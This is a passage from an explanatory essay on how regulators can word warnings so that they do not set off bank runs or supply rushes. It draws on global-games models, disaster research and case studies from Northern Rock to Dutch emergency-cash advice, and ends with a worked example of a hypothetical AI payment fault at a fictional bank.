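A threshold of 1 means that every bank that could have a run has one, and a threshold of 0 means that only banks that were bound to fail have one. A solution between the two is unstable. The rough report hardly changes the threshold. The accurate report determines whether there is a run if the news is clearly good or clearly bad. If it puts the bank's strength between about 0.29 and 0.86, whether there is a run depends on what depositors expect one another to do. Authorities should therefore worry most about accurate news that a bank is of middling strength.

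In a preliminary draft, Szkup (2014) found that more precise information can raise the threshold in some conditions and lower it in others, so there is no general rule that more detail calms people or alarms them.

Deliberately vague warnings carry their own risk. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, a 2023 paper, studies investors who do not know how reliable their information is and judge each choice by its worst case. The less reliable the information might be, the better the news they need before they will invest, and even a small change in public news can then shift that threshold a lot. A depositor deciding whether to wait is in a similar position, and may prepare for the worst thing an authority's warning could mean if it could mean almost anything.

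An authority can't keep people uninformed by saying nothing. Angeletos and Werning point out that in a crisis people watch prices and one another, as Argentines watched falling bank deposits and the forward price of the peso in 2001. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) examines what happens when people can roughly estimate withdrawals relative to the bank's strength. If their estimates are typically off by less than about 0.4, two outcomes become possible again and "runs feed on themselves". People can form such an estimate from the queue outside a branch.

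### Do people panic when they hear bad news?

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for half a century, found that people in fires, floods and explosions seldom panic. More often they look for their relatives and help strangers. *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) defines panic as a terrified flight in which people lose control of themselves and disregard everyone else. Quarantelli thought it likely only if people feel powerless and alone and believe that they may be trapped.

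Another sociologist, Lee Clarke, made the same case in *Panic* (2002), citing the mostly orderly evacuation of the World Trade Center in September 2001. American investigators estimated that more than 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit got out. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Caron Chess argued that officials who expect panic do harm by withholding facts that people need to protect themselves.

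The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how confusing information can lead far more people to flee than authorities advise. After two days of contradictory statements, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That group numbered about 3,500, but roughly 144,000 people left. They acted out of caution rather than hysteria, since they had to guess how far the danger reached and many preferred to overestimate it.

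These findings apply only partly to bank runs, because Quarantelli's definition of panic excludes most of them. Depositors can queue politely, reason correctly and still ruin a bank. Because a bank pays whoever comes first, a depositor who lets others go ahead may lose money, whereas someone who helps a stranger down a staircase usually still gets out. People in disasters rarely believe that their escape routes are closing, but depositors in a run are right to believe that they may lose their chance to withdraw.

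A 1951 experiment by the psychologist Alexander Mintz suggests that these incentives matter more than fear. Mintz gave each member of a group a string tied to a cone inside a bottle. Only one cone at a time could pass through the neck, and water rose from the bottom. When Mintz rewarded people individually for getting their cone out dry and fined them for a wet one, the cones often jammed. When people only had to get all the cones out as a group, they took turns.

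Clarke's objection to secrecy holds up better, but it needs qualifying for bank runs. People who learn the truth about a flood can protect themselves without flooding their neighbours, whereas the obvious way to protect oneself in a run is to withdraw money, which makes things worse for those who stay. A bank warning therefore needs to offer customers something else useful to do.

### Four messages that set off a rush

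On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Officials had planned to announce the loan the following Monday but had to do it on Friday morning instead. Queues formed that day, and the bank's website had trouble handling the traffic. Customers withdrew about £1 billion on the Friday and £2 billion by Monday, according to press estimates, out of some £24 billion in retail deposits.

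The loan was meant to keep the bank open, but customers mainly learned from it that the bank needed rescuing. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so most savers could lose something by waiting. On Monday afternoon the chancellor, Alistair Darling, promised that the government would guarantee all existing deposits, and the queues soon disappeared. An orderly announcement might have prevented the queues, but it would not have made the bank healthy, because the bank had lost access to its usual lenders before the leak.

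In June 2008 the US senator Charles Schumer published a letter to regulators expressing concern that IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, might fail. Over the next 11 business days, customers withdrew $1.3 billion, about 7% of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed Schumer, who replied that the supervisor should have stopped the bank's reckless lending. The Treasury's inspector general later largely agreed with Schumer. The run affected when IndyMac failed, but the underlying cause was how its managers had operated it. Even so, the only useful information Schumer had given depositors was that a senator was worried.

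The other two messages concerned supplies. In March 2012 British tanker drivers were threatening to strike. Their union had not set a date and had to give seven days' notice, and the strike never took place. On 28 March a cabinet minister, Francis Maude, said that keeping a bit of extra petrol in a jerry can in the garage was a sensible precaution. Petrol sales were 81% above normal that day and 172% the next, according to the retailers' association. A woman in York was severely burned while pouring petrol between containers in her kitchen.

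Maude's advice was wrong because a typical jerry can holds 20 litres, twice what the rules then allowed in a single metal container at home. He also gave no figure for how much petrol was enough, and petrol stations did not have enough for everyone to fill a can in the same week.

On 1 November 2021, China's commerce ministry told local governments to secure food supplies for the winter and encouraged families to store some daily necessities. Heavy rain had damaged crops, and prices of some vegetables had more than doubled in a month. The ministry didn't say in the notice how much families should store or why. Shoppers in several cities emptied shelves of rice, noodles and cooking oil, and people speculated online about a war over Taiwan. The next day a state newspaper explained that the ministry only wanted families to be ready for a local lockdown, and officials said supplies were ample.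 Press accounts describe crowded shops but give no national sales figure, so the scale of the rush is uncertain.

### Bad news with money behind it

In the spring of 2009, American regulators calmed investors by publishing bad news about the country's largest banks. They had calculated how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose if the recession deepened. The results, published on 7 May, put total losses at about $600 billion over two years. Ten of the groups needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and the regulators published each group's shortfall, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

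In the threshold model, a precise public report on banks of middling strength should be dangerous. The Treasury reduced that danger by promising, before the results came out, to provide the money to any bank that could not raise it from investors by November. Investors therefore learned both how weak each bank was and that its shortfall would be filled. Nine of the ten banks with shortfalls closed them without that help, and only GMAC, a car-loan company, needed more government money.

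Economists at the New York Fed (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino) found in 2010 that investors had already worked out roughly which banks would fall short, but learned something from the size of the gaps. This suggests that the figures themselves were useful. The study can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the promise, because regulators provided both. Other policies were also helping the banks that spring.

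A year later, in July 2010, European regulators reported that only seven of the 91 banks they tested had failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks. The test's precise figures did little to reassure people once events had shown the figures were wrong.

A promise also has to address what people fear. Many Russians withdrew cash in the first half of 2026 because they thought internet shutdowns might stop payment terminals from working. Reuters' *Central bank sees no need for extra measures* (2026) reported that cash held outside banks had grown by 17.5% in a year, to more than 19 trillion roubles. The central bank replied that it was supplying banks with all the liquidity they needed, but did not mention the shutdowns. That protected the banks but gave customers no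 reason to stop withdrawing. Higher taxes also contributed to the demand for cash by leading small businesses to prefer it.

### Advice to keep some cash at home

In May 2025 a forum of Dutch banks, shops, consumer groups and public bodies advised people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child. This should pay for three days' water, food, medicine and transport if electronic payments fail, according to the *NFPS advice* (2025) published by DNB, the Dutch central bank. The forum said people could adjust the sum to their needs and build it up over a few months by putting change aside. It added that there was enough cash to meet the extra demand.

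The advice would have been safe even if everyone had followed it. If all 18 million people in the Netherlands had started with nothing, they would have needed about €1.1 billion, or less than €90 million a week over three months.

No rush followed the advice. By February 2026, 71% of people knew about it and 58% held at least the recommended amount, according to DNB's *Majority of consumers aware of advice on cash for emergencies* (2026). A third of those with less said they hadn't got round to it yet. NL Times' *Nearly one in ten Dutch consumers keep no cash at home* reports that 19% held exactly the recommended amount and 39% held more.

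The advice may have had little effect, however. DNB's *The Dutch support cash regardless of whether they use it* found that 59% of people already kept emergency cash in February 2025, three months before the announcement. The two surveys used different questions, and some people counted in February may have had less than €70, but the results don't show a large increase.

In March 2026, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, recommended that each adult keep 1,000 kronor in cash. Its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* describes this as enough for a week's essential purchases. According to its *Payments Report 2026*, the bank reached the figure by taking official estimates of what people spend on food and adding a little. The bank tells households that a smaller sum also helps. It also recommends having cards from two networks (such as Visa and Mastercard) and a mobile payment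 service, and knowing the PIN for a physical card.

These alternatives reduce the demand for banknotes in an outage. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Payments and cash in times of crisis* also advises people to store a week's food first, so that they have less to pay for. Just over 40% of Swedish households already had the recommended cash, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026).

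In both countries the advice came before any particular failure, and nobody had to hurry. People hear the same advice differently during a scare. *Keep cash at home in case of cyberattacks* (The Brussels Times, 1 December 2026) reported that Tom Dechaene, who had just retired after more than ten years supervising Belgian banks, recommended keeping a modest amount of cash at home. He said it was "only a matter of time" before a cyberattack took a European bank offline for days. His advice was much like DNB's, but readers had to decide what "modest" meant just after reading that even respectable banks could freeze.

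### How much cash people take in a crisis

Cash withdrawals in a crisis can be large without being a run. In *Keep calm and carry cash*, a European Central Bank (ECB) study, Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) estimated how many extra banknotes people withdrew because of four crises. They predicted normal demand from earlier patterns and, where possible, from places the crisis had not affected, then compared it with actual demand. The last column below shows their totals divided by population.

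| Crisis | Extra cash | Period | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the coronavirus pandemic, euro area | €19.5 billion | 90 days | about €57 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, five nearby euro countries | €211 million | one month | about €12 |
| Greek debt crisis | €11.2 billion | six months | about €1,000 |

In the month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, demand for cash in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Finland rose by 36%, but this was only about €12 a person, and the extra demand had stopped growing by the third week. In Greece in 2015, people had reason to doubt that their banks would survive or that their deposits would remain in euros, so advice to keep €70 at home could not have satisfied them. They kept withdrawing money until the government closed the banks and limited how much they could take out.

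The fourth crisis was the power cut that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Card spending in the affected areas fell by about 42%, and many cash machines stopped working. Cash withdrawals jumped in the Canary and Balearic Islands, where nothing had failed. The next day, withdrawals on the mainland rose far above normal as people replaced the cash they had spent and perhaps took some extra. Authorities should therefore expect a rush for cash after service returns, and also in areas the outage didn't reach.

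Faella and Zamora-Pérez argue that household cash protects other people too, because those who have it can keep buying and shops can keep selling. They are central bank staff who work on banknotes, so they have a professional interest in cash, but the argument is sound for short outages. Cash that people already hold also reduces the next rush to withdraw it. Before the power cut, 39% of Spaniards kept some in reserve.

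### What the calmer messages had in common

| Message | Who is affected | What to do | How much is enough | Backstop | When news will follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock leak | One bank | Nothing given | Nothing given | Loan to the bank; full guarantee came later | Nothing given |
| Schumer's letter | One bank | Nothing for depositors | Nothing given | Nothing new | Nothing given |
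| Maude's remark | Drivers | Store petrol | "A bit" | Little that drivers could rely on | Nothing given |
| China's notice | All families | Store necessities | "A certain amount" | Orders to secure supplies | Nothing given |
| US stress tests | 19 named banks | Raise capital | An exact sum for each | Treasury money | Fixed deadlines |
| Dutch cash advice | Everyone | Keep cash, build it up slowly | €70 and €30 | Enough banknotes | No deadline needed |

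These six well-known messages are suggestive evidence, but not proof, that leaving out these elements caused the rushes. People remember clumsy statements that were followed by a rush and forget the many that nobody acted on. The situations also differed, since Northern Rock and IndyMac were in serious trouble while the Dutch payment system was working normally. Maude and the Chinese ministry did tell people what to do, but their advice was the problem because they recommended buying things that shops could not supply to everyone at once.

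### Tell everyone, wait, or tell the engineers first

The best argument for telling everyone at once is that people will find out something anyway. In Angeletos and Werning's model, market prices combine what individuals know, and they reveal more when individuals have more accurate information. If the authority stays silent, a falling share price may become the public signal, without any explanation or promise from the authority. Openness also lets people prepare, and officials who have admitted bad news before are easier to believe when they have good news.

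The main objection to warning the public is that accurate news about a bank of middling strength can start a run that would not have happened if the authority had stayed silent. Disaster research doesn't answer this objection, because depositors can cause a run even if they withdraw their money calmly. An authority can answer it with a backstop, but only if it has one ready.

Delay gives officials time to arrange the backstop and check their facts. In Morris and Shin's model, people give an early and inaccurate bulletin more weight than it deserves, which is another reason to wait. The main objection to waiting is that the news may leak. If the chance of a leak is 10% each day, it is 27% over three days and 65% over ten. Officials at Northern Rock wanted only four more days, but lost control of the announcement. A leak may also reach well-connected depositors first, letting them withdraw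 their money before everyone else.

The third approach is to tell those who can repair the fault before telling the public. Security researchers usually do this with software flaws. Large web hosts received the PHP fixes early this way, and Sabin reported that AI companies warned the NSA privately before its announcement in December. The approach suits technical faults because each repair removes some of the danger, and depositors cannot make those repairs.

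Its main weakness is that somebody has to be left out, as most site owners were when the PHP secret leaked. A leak also becomes more likely as more firms need the repair, because more people have to be told.

If engineers can fix a fault within days, it is usually best to tell them before the public, provided that the authority has a public statement and a backstop ready to release within an hour of a leak. The case for waiting is weaker if customers are already losing money or could protect themselves without harming others, because each day of silence then leaves them worse off. A danger that will last years, such as weak encryption, can't realistically be kept secret for long, so officials mainly have to choose how to word the warning, and they can't control which words others repeat. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) took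 its headline from the NSA's warning rather than the calmer joint statement issued the same day.

### One warning, written twice

Suppose that an AI system at an imaginary bank, Aldbrook, has wrongly blocked some customers' payments. A regulator could announce it like this:

> We are aware of a serious problem with artificial intelligence systems at Aldbrook Bank. Customers should remain vigilant. There is no need to panic. We will provide further information in due course.

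Or, if the facts allow it, like this:

> A fault in the AI system that screens payments at Aldbrook Bank has delayed about 2,000 payments since Monday. Engineers have switched the system off and checked every balance against a separate copy of the records. The balances are correct. No other bank uses this system. If your payment is late, Aldbrook staff will send it today if you call. Cards and cash machines are working, so you do not need to move your money. If you want some cash at home, £60 for each adult is enough for three days. The central bank will lend Aldbrook all the cash it needs. If Aldbrook closed, the deposit insurer would pay you up to £100,000 within two working days. We will publish the next statement at 6 p.m. today, even if nothing has changed.

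Suppose Aldbrook's real strength is 0.6 and depositors who leave get 0.7. Before any warning, depositors expect to get 0.5 if they wait and the bank fails, so the run threshold is 0.4 and the bank is safe. Their private impressions of the bank's strength are typically off by 0.1. The table shows the model's results for both warnings, and for the detailed warning without the regulator's promises.

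| Warning | What depositors expect if the bank fails | Strength they read into the warning | Run threshold | Result for Aldbrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | – | 0.4 | No run |
| Vague | 0.2 | 0.4, typically out by 0.5 | 0.67 | Run |
| Detailed, without promises | 0.5 | 0.6, typically out by 0.1 | 0 or 1 | Either |
| Detailed, with fast insurance | 0.68 | 0.6, typically out by 0.1 | 0 | No run |
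| Detailed, with central bank loans | 0.5 | 0.8, typically out by 0.1 | 0 | No run |

The vague warning does harm mainly by making depositors doubt the insurance, much as a report of an AI-assisted attack would. It also hints that the bank is weak, but this adds only about 0.04 to the threshold.

The detailed warning without promises is more truthful and more useful, but it still leaves Aldbrook exposed, because everybody now knows that the bank is middling and that everybody else knows it. Fast insurance solves this by making depositors almost indifferent between waiting and leaving. For companies with more than £100,000 in the bank, the loan matters more, because it raises the share of deposits that Aldbrook can lose without failing. In this example either promise is enough, but only if people believe it. The numbers are invented, and a real authority could not measure them, but the ranking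 does not depend on their exact values.

The other elements have effects that this simple model leaves out. Stating who is affected protects other banks, whose customers might otherwise assume that their own bank has the same fault. It does some harm to Aldbrook, which might prefer not to be named, but leaving the name out would be worse if customers could guess it or if they suspected several banks.

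Telling customers what to do gives the 2,000 people with late payments a better option than closing their accounts. Recommending a specific amount of cash limits congestion at cash machines. If 40,000 of the bank's customers each withdraw £60, the total is £2.4 million. If they choose their own amount and each withdraw £500, the total is £20 million, and some machines will run out. The recommendation may also prompt withdrawals by people who had not thought of taking cash, so a country that already has standing advice can repeat the usual amount.

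Announcing when the next statement will come gives people a reason to wait a few hours before deciding whether to withdraw, though missing that deadline would be worse than not setting one. Announcing a time can also backfire if customers think the regulator will use the statement to freeze withdrawals. They would then hurry to get their money out first, much as Chinese investors hurried to sell when a trading halt approached in January 2016.

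Officials usually write vague warnings because they don't yet know much. On the first morning, the regulator may not know how many payments the fault has delayed or whether the balances are correct. If it reassures people and is wrong, they will be less likely to believe its next statement. But it does know how deposit insurance works, whether the central bank will lend, and when it will next speak to the public. It can include all of that in its first announcement and admit that engineers are still checking the records.
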